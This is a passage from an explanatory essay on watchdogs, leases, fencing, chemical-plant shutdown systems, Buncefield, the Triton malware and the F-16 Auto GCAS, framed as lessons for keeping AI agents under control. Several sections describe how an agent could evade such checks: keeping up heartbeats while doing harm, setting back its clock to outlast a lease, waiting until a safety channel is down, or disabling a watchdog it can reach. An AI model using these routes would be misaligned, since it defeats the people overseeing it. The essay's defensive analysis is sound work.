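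Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. It could also point to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), for which the US government had asked NASA engineers to look for electronic causes of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The only known causes were accelerator pedals that stuck or became trapped. NASA's engineers cautioned that a lack of proof did not clear the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show such complex software to be free of errors.

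The jury found against Toyota in October 2013, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict doesn't establish that a dead task caused the crash, since nobody recorded one in Bookout's car. Barr's criticism of the watchdog and NASA's finding can both be right, because a watchdog may be unable to detect a failure even if that failure has never caused an accident.

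Ganssle had described a remedy two years before the trial. Each task adds one to its own counter every time it runs. A separate watchdog task reads the counters at intervals and sends the heartbeat only if every count lies between a minimum and a maximum. A task meant to run every 50 milliseconds should show a count of about 20 after a second. If the task has stopped running, its counter stays at zero, the watchdog task withholds the heartbeat, and the hardware timer restarts the processor. The designer has to measure how often each task normally runs to set the limits, but the watchdog needs no information about what the tasks compute.

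### Why silence is ambiguous

A watchdog timer is close to its processor, so the signal between them takes almost no time. Computers that monitor each other over a network have a harder problem, because messages can arrive late or get lost.

Suppose computer A expects a message from computer B every second and has heard nothing for ten. B may have crashed or be working slowly, or its messages may be stuck in the network. A has received the same information in each case, so it has to make the same decision. Waiting longer won't necessarily tell A which has happened if there is no limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace several well-known impossibility results in computing to this difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a very slow one.

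One proposal is to accept detectors that make mistakes and to describe those mistakes precisely. A detector is complete if it eventually suspects every machine that has crashed. Its accuracy requirement limits how often it suspects machines that are still working. Failures of completeness are missed crashes, while failures of accuracy cause spurious trips if the detector controls a switch.

In one of their designs, every machine regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If machine B's message is late, machine A adds B to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, A removes B from the list and allows B more time in future. When network delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the time A allows eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. But A then takes longer to notice a real crash.

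Chandra and Toueg prove that a group of machines can reach a common decision even if the detector makes infinitely many mistakes. The proof assumes that a majority of the machines are working, that the detector eventually suspects every crashed machine permanently, and that it eventually stops suspecting at least one working machine. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, the group may never decide, but its members will not reach conflicting decisions. The method tolerates these errors because a suspicion is only a hint, and a suspected machine keeps running.

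A watchdog has to act on its suspicions, so its errors do more harm. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs that expels any machine it suspects of crashing, even if the machine is still working. This hides mistakes from the other programs, because every suspected machine is soon out of the system. But each premature suspicion removes a working machine, and too many can shut the system down. Isis therefore waited more than 10 seconds before suspecting a machine, a limit based on the worst delays its designers expected rather than on typical ones.

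### Cutting off a machine that may still be running

A machine suspected of having failed may need to be expelled because it may come back. Suppose two computers can write to a bank's ledger, but only one is allowed to at a time. The first freezes for half a minute, and the second takes over. The first then resumes where it left off and overwrites a new balance with an old one.

Sending the first computer an order to stop would not prevent this, because the order might get lost or the computer might finish writing before reading it. Something has to block the first computer's access to the ledger before the second starts work. An operator or an automatic controller can cut its power, or the storage system can refuse its requests. This out-of-band stop, which engineers call fencing, protects the ledger whether the first computer has crashed or is merely slow. If the suspicion was wrong, the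 owner loses some useful work but the accounts stay correct.

### Permission that expires

Fencing a machine requires access to its power supply or the resources it uses, but a lease can stop a machine that nobody can reach. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. The paper introduced leases to keep copies of files consistent across a network.

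In their example, a workstation fetches a program file from a server and receives a 10-second lease on it. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If somebody wants to install a new version and the server cannot reach the workstation, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. The server does not need to contact the workstation, because after the lease expires the workstation must check with the server before using its copy again.

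A lease gives an agent permission to work that expires unless its owner renews it. The owner can stop the agent by not renewing the lease. The agent will also stop if the link to its owner fails, whereas an agent that works until it receives a stop order would keep working. Proposals for expiring licences on AI chips rely on the same idea.

The price is that lost messages can stop a healthy agent. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and the agent makes three attempts to renew it in that time. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.01, all three fail with probability

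0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

so the lease ends wrongly about once in a million periods. For a single agent running without a break, that is about once in 23 months. An operator with 10,000 such agents would see about 14 wrongful stops a day.

The calculation depends on the attempts failing independently. A network fault that lasts a full minute makes all three fail. If such faults occur once a month, they will cause far more wrongful stops than the calculation predicts, and a fourth attempt within the same minute would not help.

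If the owner decides to stop the agent just after renewing its lease, the agent can keep taking actions that require the lease for up to 60 seconds, plus any clock error. In 60 seconds, it could send 60 payments at one a second, or 60,000 at a thousand a second. A 10-second lease would cut the maximum delay to 10 seconds, plus any clock error. But with the same three attempts, there would be six times as many periods in which a lease could end wrongly, and a 10-second network fault would be enough to end one.

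The time limit depends on the clocks at both ends. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long the holder should treat a lease as valid:

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε).

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the length of the lease at the server, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message takes to travel, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time each machine needs to process it, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. If travel and processing take 0.1 seconds in total and the clocks may differ by 0.4 seconds, the holder of a 60-second lease should stop after 59.5 seconds.

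If the lease holder's clock runs fast, the agent stops or renews early, which is only a nuisance. If the clock runs one per cent slow, a 60-second lease lasts about 60.6 seconds, and the agent may still be acting after the owner believes it has stopped. A fast clock at the server creates the same danger. Gray and Cheriton regard such errors as much rarer than crashes and broken links, and note that machines can detect them quickly by exchanging the time.

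The lease guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not machines that behave in arbitrary ways. The workstation itself checks whether its lease has expired, so the stop is in-band, and an agent that could set back the clock or skip the check could carry on. Fencing closes this gap if the storage system or the bank refuses any request without a current lease. A separate chip that the agent cannot alter could also keep the time and cut the power when the lease expires.

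### Software that is running but doing the wrong thing

Watchdogs that respond to a missing heartbeat can catch crashes, hangs and lost links, because all of these interrupt the signal. The agent's capability hardly matters for these failures, since even a very capable program stops sending heartbeats when it freezes.

Watchdog timers cannot catch an agent that keeps sending its signals while doing harm. Even simple software can fail this way. Ganssle describes a kitchen extractor fan that began running only at high speed and flashing its lights, then switched itself on and off at random all evening until its owner cut the power at the breaker panel. Ganssle didn't know whether the fan contained a watchdog, but doubted that a conventional one would have helped. A basic timer shows that software is running, and a window watchdog shows that its timing is about right. Neither detects corrupted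 data unless the corruption also disrupts the signal.

A question-and-answer watchdog has the same limit, because the arithmetic it checks is unrelated to the agent's purpose. An agent that is emptying a bank account can still multiply two numbers correctly and on time. If it needs to keep running to finish the job, it also has a reason to send every heartbeat and renew every lease on time, and a more capable agent will be better at both.

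A lease can stop such an agent only if the issuer has some other reason to refuse renewal. If a program renews the lease every time the agent asks, the lease will stop only agents that no longer ask. A person could instead review the agent's latest actions before each renewal, in which case the agent would also stop if the reviewer were absent. The reviewer would have to understand those actions well enough to recognise harmful ones before the lease expired.

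## Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants

A watchdog that measures what a machine does, instead of checking that its software is running, can catch software that runs but does the wrong thing. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation machines both treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays, and their control programs shared routines and at least one bug. The Therac-20 also had protective circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer. In the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) gave much of that job to the software.

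*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses from the Therac-25 between June 1985 and January 1987. Two of them happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The operator entered X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back up and changed the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because the operator finished it within the eight seconds or so that the software took to set the machine's magnets. The screen then showed an electron treatment while some of the machine's settings were still for X-rays. AECL, the manufacturer, reproduced the fault and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, more than a hundred times a typical treatment dose. One of the Tyler patients died three weeks after the accident.

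Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of correcting an entry blew the fuses because the Therac-20 had the same bug. Its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

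The circuits worked without any information about the program, but their success also hid the bug. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody found out why until patients elsewhere had died. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no justification for the figure.

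AECL's later plan for correcting the machine included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single high pulse, whatever the software does. The original check waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for the machine to deliver a fatal dose.

### A limit on pressure, level or temperature

Refineries and chemical plants apply the same principle through safety-instrumented systems, in which transmitters act as the sensor, a logic solver applies the rule, and valves act as the switch. According to *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* (2022), an advisory from Singapore's computer emergency team, SingCERT, these systems isolate or shut down any process that goes outside its safe limits.

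Suppose a reactor normally runs at 10 bar and its vessel could burst at 20. An ordinary controller adjusts the feed to hold the pressure near 10. A watchdog with its own pressure transmitter, logic solver and feed valve shuts off the feed if the pressure reaches 15. It does this whether the pressure rose because a control valve jammed, an operator made a mistake or somebody sabotaged the controller.

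The designer sets the limit at 15 bar to leave room for the pressure to keep rising while the valve closes. If the pressure can rise by at most half a bar per second and the valve takes four seconds to close, the pressure peaks at about 17 bar. The designer needs to know the chemistry to calculate this, because some reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops. Such a reactor would need a lower limit and perhaps emergency cooling. As with the car's braking rule, the designer has to understand the process but not the controller.

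Emergency shutdown systems can halt a process without human approval. The energy trade publication E&E News describes Triconex, a widely used make of shutdown equipment, as "designed to act, not to warn", like a household circuit breaker.

A plant's designer also decides in advance which vessel each transmitter sits on and which valve its trip closes. Many such questions are still open for AI. Feldgoise and colleagues list what somebody would have to work out before ordering an AI system to shut down, including where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

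### How often the watchdog will miss

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission set out how reliable these systems must be. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. A shutdown system may sit idle for years, so a seized valve can go unnoticed until a test or an emergency. The standards therefore use the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system will fail to act when the process crosses a limit. They divide these probabilities into four safety integrity levels.

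| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | One miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

These ranges apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year.

A channel is one complete chain of sensor, logic and valve. Some of its faults cause a needless shutdown, and the equipment's own diagnostics reveal others. Dangerous undetected failures are those that would prevent a needed shutdown and stay hidden until the next full test. Engineers write the rate of these failures as λ<sub>DU</sub>, shortened here to λ.

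If a channel works at the time of a test, the probability that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The probability therefore starts at zero and climbs in an almost straight line to λ*T*, where *T* is the time between tests. Its average is half the final value:

PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ λ*T*/2.

Take one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a test every year, or 8,760 hours. The average probability of failure on demand is

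0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044,

or one miss in about 230 demands. This puts the channel in level 2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that the same number is the average fraction of time for which the protection is down. Here that is about 38 hours a year. Monthly tests would cut it to about three hours.

If the pressure exceeds its limit once every ten years, the plant should have an unprotected surge about once every 2,300 years. This estimate holds only if surges are no more or less likely when the shutdown channel has failed.

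### Voting and shared causes

The obvious way to reduce misses is to add a second channel and let either one shut the plant down, an arrangement called one-out-of-two (1oo2). The plant is then unprotected only while both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval. For the channels above, that average is 0.000026, or one miss in about 39,000 demands.

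Few pairs of channels are fully independent. A blocked pipe may feed both pressure transmitters, or one technician may miscalibrate both. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes the root causes of such failures from the coupling factors, which are the shared features that make components fail together.

Engineers write β for the fraction of failures that strike both channels. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of plant control equipment, gives a formula that reduces to the following when tests find every fault:

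PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ (1 − β)²(λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

With β at 10 per cent, independent failures contribute 0.00002 and shared failures contribute 0.00044, for a total of 0.00046. The second channel cuts misses by a factor of about ten, whereas independent channels would have cut them by a factor of 170. More than 95 per cent of the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

Designers can also require channels to agree before the plant shuts down. 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the standard's formulas for the common arrangements. For the same channels, annual tests and β of 10 per cent, they give these results if repairs take a negligible time:

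| Arrangement | Channels that must call for a trip | Average probability of failure on demand | Effect of one false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only one | 0.0044 | Plant stops |
| 1oo2 | Either of two | 0.00046 | Plant stops |
| 2oo2 | Both of two | 0.0088 | Plant keeps running |
| 2oo3 | Any two of three | 0.00050 | Plant keeps running |

A third channel doesn't reduce misses here. Plants pay for it to avoid spurious trips, which cost a refinery money much as a needless trading halt costs a market. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm once in ten years. With 1oo2 voting, the plant would stop for no reason about once in five years. With 2oo3 voting, it would stop only if a second channel gave a false alarm before staff had repaired the first. If repairs take three days, this would happen about once in 2,000 years. Shared faults would again be the larger problem. If a tenth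 of false alarms affected all the channels at once, those alarms would stop the plant about once a century.

Voting avoids the trade-off between misses and spurious trips that comes with a single limit, because it uses more measurements. But adding identical channels cannot bring the probability of a miss below 0.00044, the part due to failures the channels share. Getting below that requires channels that are less alike, such as a float and a radar gauge from different makers measuring the level in the same tank.

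The quality of the tests matters too, because failures that a test misses stay in the equipment for the rest of its life. Yokogawa's formulas include a term for these failures. Suppose the annual test of a single channel finds 90 per cent of dangerous failures, and the plant keeps the equipment for 15 years. The failures that the test finds contribute 0.0039 to the average, and those it misses contribute 0.0066. The total of 0.0105 moves the channel from level 2 down to level 1.

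### The level switch at Buncefield

Even this correction assumes that a test leaves the equipment no worse than before. At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, a test could leave a safety switch disabled.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into the depot's Tank 912, which held six million litres. *Buncefield*, the 2011 account of the causes by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), reports that the tank's gauge stuck at 3.05 the next morning. The level shown in the control room stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. Three alarms were set at successively higher levels, but all of them relied on that gauge, so none sounded.

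An independent high-level switch above those alarms should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It did not trip, and at 5.37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 6.01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

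The switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. If the floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved and triggered the shutdown. A lever on the outside let staff test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever had the same effect as lifting the weight, so a successful test showed that the magnet and the alarm circuit worked. Afterwards, staff had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there.

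The lever also had a lower position. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same switch for detecting low levels, and staff tested it for that use by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed protection against overfilling, lowering the lever disabled the switch. The padlock was meant to prevent this, but TAV did not make that clear to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after each test.

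A technician could therefore carry out the test correctly, record a pass and leave the tank with no protection until the next test. During that time the probability of failure on demand would be 1, however reliable the magnet and the wiring were. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that the switch passed maintenance tests while operating staff said it did not work.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn spring, from systematic ones, such as a design error or a bad procedure. The formulas above cover random failures. For systematic ones, the standard relies on reviews, documentation and competent staff, which were missing at Buncefield. The regulators found that a rigorous design review could have removed the fault. TAV later fitted a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

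The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers neglected both. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and often nobody logged the fault. In 2004, Tank 912 had stayed in use for about three months while an earlier switch was out of order. A neighbouring tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. Staff relied more on each device because the other was unreliable.

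The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the valves on the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. Auditors who visited the site checked that it had safety systems but didn't check whether they worked.

A slightly better rule might have caught the stuck gauge before the switch was needed. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm if the level reading stayed still while fuel was flowing in. Comparing these two measurements requires little more understanding than the original alarms did. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* emphasizes keeping fuel inside the tank with high-integrity systems.

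### Triton, 2017

The switch at Buncefield was disabled unintentionally, but in 2017 intruders deliberately reprogrammed the shutdown system of the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the Triton malware altered the controllers' built-in software in memory and gave the intruders complete remote control of them.

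The intruders' final aim is still uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others designed Triton to disable the safety system while making it appear to work normally. A dangerous rise in pressure would then not have triggered a shutdown. According to E&E News, Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the first investigation, said the worst case included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

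The malware accidentally shut the refinery down twice. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) dates the first shutdown to 2 June, when one controller tripped. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the trip to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

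At 7.43 pm on 4 August, six controllers tripped. The engineers in the control room found nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant, and the process was in fact running normally. Investigators later established that the controllers had detected a mismatch between the copies of the program held by their redundant processors. Because the controllers were fail-safe, the mismatch led to a shutdown. This time the owners called in a wider investigation, which found the malware. The refinery stayed down for ten days.

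The check compared copies of a program and contained no description of an attack. It caught the intruders because, as the FBI explains, their software had bugs. If they had given every processor the same altered program, the comparison would have found no difference, so the check would have been less useful against more skilled programmers.

The June trip was complete and left the plant in a safe state. But the refinery's staff mistook it for a fault in the watchdog and restarted the plant with the malware still in place. Borger's colleagues in Chicago had reset breakers for years in much the same way. A trip with no visible cause looks like a spurious one, and owners under pressure to resume production have a strong reason to treat it that way. A plant could guard against this by requiring somebody to explain each trip before a restart and, as part of that, to compare the controller's program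 with a trusted copy kept elsewhere.

According to the FBI, the intruders later got back into a file server to collect information on how the refinery had responded to the August shutdown.

### Why the calculated figures do not cover an attack

The failure formula starts from a rate, such as one failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate from records of valves and transmitters, which wear out in similar ways at thousands of sites. They have no such records for attacks on a particular controller. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, but the timing of an attack depends on what the attackers want and how far they have got.

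A second channel with an identical controller also adds little protection against an attack that works on both. The Triton malware was built for a particular model of controller running particular software, and it compromised at least six of them. A designer may reasonably assume that a tenth of random failures affect both channels, but the figure may be close to 100 per cent for malware that can enter either channel by the same route.

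The largest change is in timing. The channel in the worked example is down for about 38 hours a year, so a random surge in pressure has a 0.0044 probability of occurring while it is down. An opponent who can find out when the channel is down can wait until then to raise the pressure, and one who can disable the channel can do so first. In either case the probability of a miss is 1, because the surge and the outage no longer have to coincide by chance.

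A safety integrity level is therefore a poor guide to how well a watchdog would hold against an agent trying to get past it. A level 3 system with a network connection to the agent might be easier to defeat than a level 1 system that the agent cannot reach. The figures are still useful for assessing protection against ordinary faults, including those of a capable agent that has no interest in the watchdog. They also show how much protection a plant loses through shared parts, which an opponent would look for first.

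### Separation, keys and trips without software

Safety engineers say an opponent should never be able to reach the watchdog. The FBI recommends that plants keep the safety system on an isolated network, lock its controllers in cabinets, and never connect the workstations that program it to any other network. If other computers need its data, a one-way gateway can send readings out without letting commands in.

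Triconex controllers have a key switch on the front that must be set to "program" before their program can be changed. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in that position. The refinery's safety system was also connected to its operations network. *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, by the computer security company Trend Micro, describes this as contrary to best practice. Standard precautions would therefore probably have stopped these intruders from changing the controllers, however skilled they were, even if nobody had detected them.

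These precautions have to stay in place through years of routine work. Buncefield's equipment lacked a padlock that the installers had mistaken for an anti-tampering device. At Petro Rabigh, somebody left an anti-tampering key in the wrong position. The equipment at both sites still appeared to work normally, so nothing in the daily routine would have prompted anyone to correct the mistake. The FBI and SingCERT both recommend an audible or visible alarm whenever the key is in the program position, and regular audits of the keys.

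Isolation is also never quite complete, because engineers have to bring in new files on a laptop or memory stick to update the programs and change the limits. The FBI advises scanning these first, but a scan mainly finds known threats. The people who do this work and any shared passwords also weaken the isolation, and they matter just as much for the independence of controls in AI laboratories.

A key switch on a controller gives firm protection only if the hardware enforces it. If the controller's software merely reads the switch's position, an intruder who has replaced that software can ignore the switch. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the radiation accidents, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use.

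The most robust watchdogs therefore contain no software. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel overcomes it. The spring acts as the sensor, the rule and the switch, and nobody can reprogram it over a network. To disable it, somebody has to go to the vessel with a tool. The Therac-20's protective circuits also worked without software. If a refinery's relief valves can handle the largest possible surge, intruders who control every computer on the site still can't burst a vessel by raising the pressure.

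Mechanical safety devices can enforce only simple rules. A relief valve opens at one set pressure. It can't apply a lower limit when the vessel is hot, or compare the amount of fuel entering a tank with the rise in its level. Programmable controllers replaced relays partly because operators wanted such rules, and partly because changing a program is cheaper than rewiring a cabinet. A relief valve also discharges the vessel's contents, and if they are toxic, the plant needs a flare or scrubber to treat them. That equipment needs its own protection.

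A relief valve also does not respond to anything that happens below its limit. Intruders could take over the controller of a pharmaceutical plant and change the proportions of the ingredients while keeping the pressure, level and temperature within their normal ranges. None of the plant's shutdown devices would trip, even if they all worked perfectly and the intruders could not reach them. To catch the change, someone would have to measure the product's composition and know what it should be.

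## The autopilot that overrides fighter pilots

A refinery's shutdown system can usually make a process safe by closing valves, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a watchdog that takes control from the pilot must also steer the aircraft out of danger. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014, does this with a single manoeuvre.

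Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times. These warnings were in-band, meaning they relied on the pilot to act, and the pilot was unconscious. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

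A conscious pilot is far more capable than Auto GCAS. The pilot can plan an attack, judge the weather and evade a missile, while Auto GCAS relies mainly on the aircraft's position, its motion and the height of the ground.

### The last moment for a pull-up

While the pilot flies, the system repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, raised by a safety buffer.
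3. If the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps control.
4. If the path touches the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the ground, the system hands back control.

The autopilot predicts its own recovery, which is always the same manoeuvre, so its designers did not have to model what the pilot might do next.

A simplified calculation shows when the system has to act. Suppose an aircraft is diving at angle θ and speed *v*. Rolling level takes *t* seconds, and the pull-up then bends the path upwards with acceleration *a*. The height lost is

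(*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos θ) + *vt* sin θ.

In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g supports the aircraft's weight, leaving about 4 g to bend its path. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, the pull-up loses about 470 metres. One second of rolling adds about 180 metres, so the system must act no lower than about 650 metres above the ground. At twice the speed, that minimum rises to about 2,200 metres.

A real recovery roughly fits the formula. EurAsian Times reports that the system took control of an F-22 fighter flying at 800 miles per hour, 4,520 feet above the sea, with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it lost about 850 metres of altitude. The formula gives 840 metres, assuming no time is spent rolling. The close match is partly luck, since the formula treats speed and acceleration as constant and the F-22 has a different version of the system.

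### Why the system waits

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The FAA VAIL Project explains in an introduction to ground-collision avoidance that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough to get it switched off. A false activation can therefore leave pilots unprotected on later flights.

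To find out how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by the time left before a pull-up would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would have acted before then. In the worked example, the system should therefore take over between about 910 and 650 metres. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the operational requirement as "both aggressive and timely".

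Waiting also makes a simple rule more accurate. At 2,000 metres, a diving pilot may be attacking a target or may have fainted, and the aircraft's speed and angle can be the same in both cases. By 900 metres an alert pilot would have pulled up, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The system can therefore distinguish an attack from a faint without measuring consciousness, but only because pilots normally want to avoid the ground.

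Pilots who fly low on purpose can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. They can also turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues say this option helped win their trust.

### When the system must not act

The rule about doing no harm lets the pilot interrupt a recovery. It also keeps the system from acting during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The rule about not interfering keeps the system from acting during landings, because every normal landing path meets the ground.

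Auto GCAS must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, which is the opposite of a fail-safe design. With a faulty navigation unit, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers preferred to leave the pilot in control. That is sensible when the pilot is usually competent and the watchdog is only a backup. It is much more dangerous when the watchdog is there because nobody can trust the agent.

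### Saves and losses

According to DefenceTalk, working US Air Force F-16s hit the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force then tested Auto GCAS on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. If real emergencies resembled the tests, the failure rate would be below about one in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate does not cover dives in which the system's rules keep it inactive.

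The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, about six years after the system entered service, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. That is nearly two pilots a year, close to the rate at which people had been dying in these crashes. The comparison is rough because the amount and kind of flying differed between the two periods.

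Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the software, counts only one of them.

The evidence is clearer when a pilot has lost consciousness. Popular Science describes two cases over a Nevada test range where the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. Because Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, the plane stays safe only if the pilot wakes up or the system acts again.

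AFRL says that collisions with the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of them. Even by that estimate, about a quarter of the deaths would remain. F-16s still crash for reasons that a pull-up can't fix. One hit a field after partly losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*), and another was lost in September 2026 after a possible bird strike (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*).

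The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of aircraft will get it. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no near-term plans for such a system on airliners.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one. The architecture's motto comes from the title of a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

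Hobbs and colleagues set out why the method works. Let *A* be the set of allowed states, such as every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. Some allowed states are already hopeless. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine inside a smaller set, *S*, from which the backup controller can still avoid trouble:

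*S* = {*x* : φ(*t*; *x*) ∈ *A* for every *t* ≥ 0}.

Here φ(*t*; *x*) is the state that the machine reaches if it starts at *x* and the backup controller runs for time *t*.

The monitor predicts the state that each command from the main controller would lead to, and lets the command through only if that state is in *S*. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and by definition it keeps the machine in *S*. A machine that starts in *S* therefore never leaves it, whatever the main controller commands.

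Because no computer can simulate the backup controller forever, the designer shows that the recovery ends within a fixed time in a condition the machine can hold indefinitely, such as circling at constant height. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise, so a quick recovery also makes the monitor more accurate.

Such watchdogs are harder to combine than ones that only stop an agent, because two recovery manoeuvres can conflict, while two orders to stop never do. An aircraft may need to turn left to avoid a mountain and right to stay out of forbidden airspace. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, even if the aircraft then enters the forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost more and take longer to build. The FAA VAIL Project recommends limiting each safety system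 to one kind of danger to keep it simple.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, including AI pilots. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used it to test a run-time assurance system called Guardrails, which takes over gradually. The aircraft receives the command

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>.

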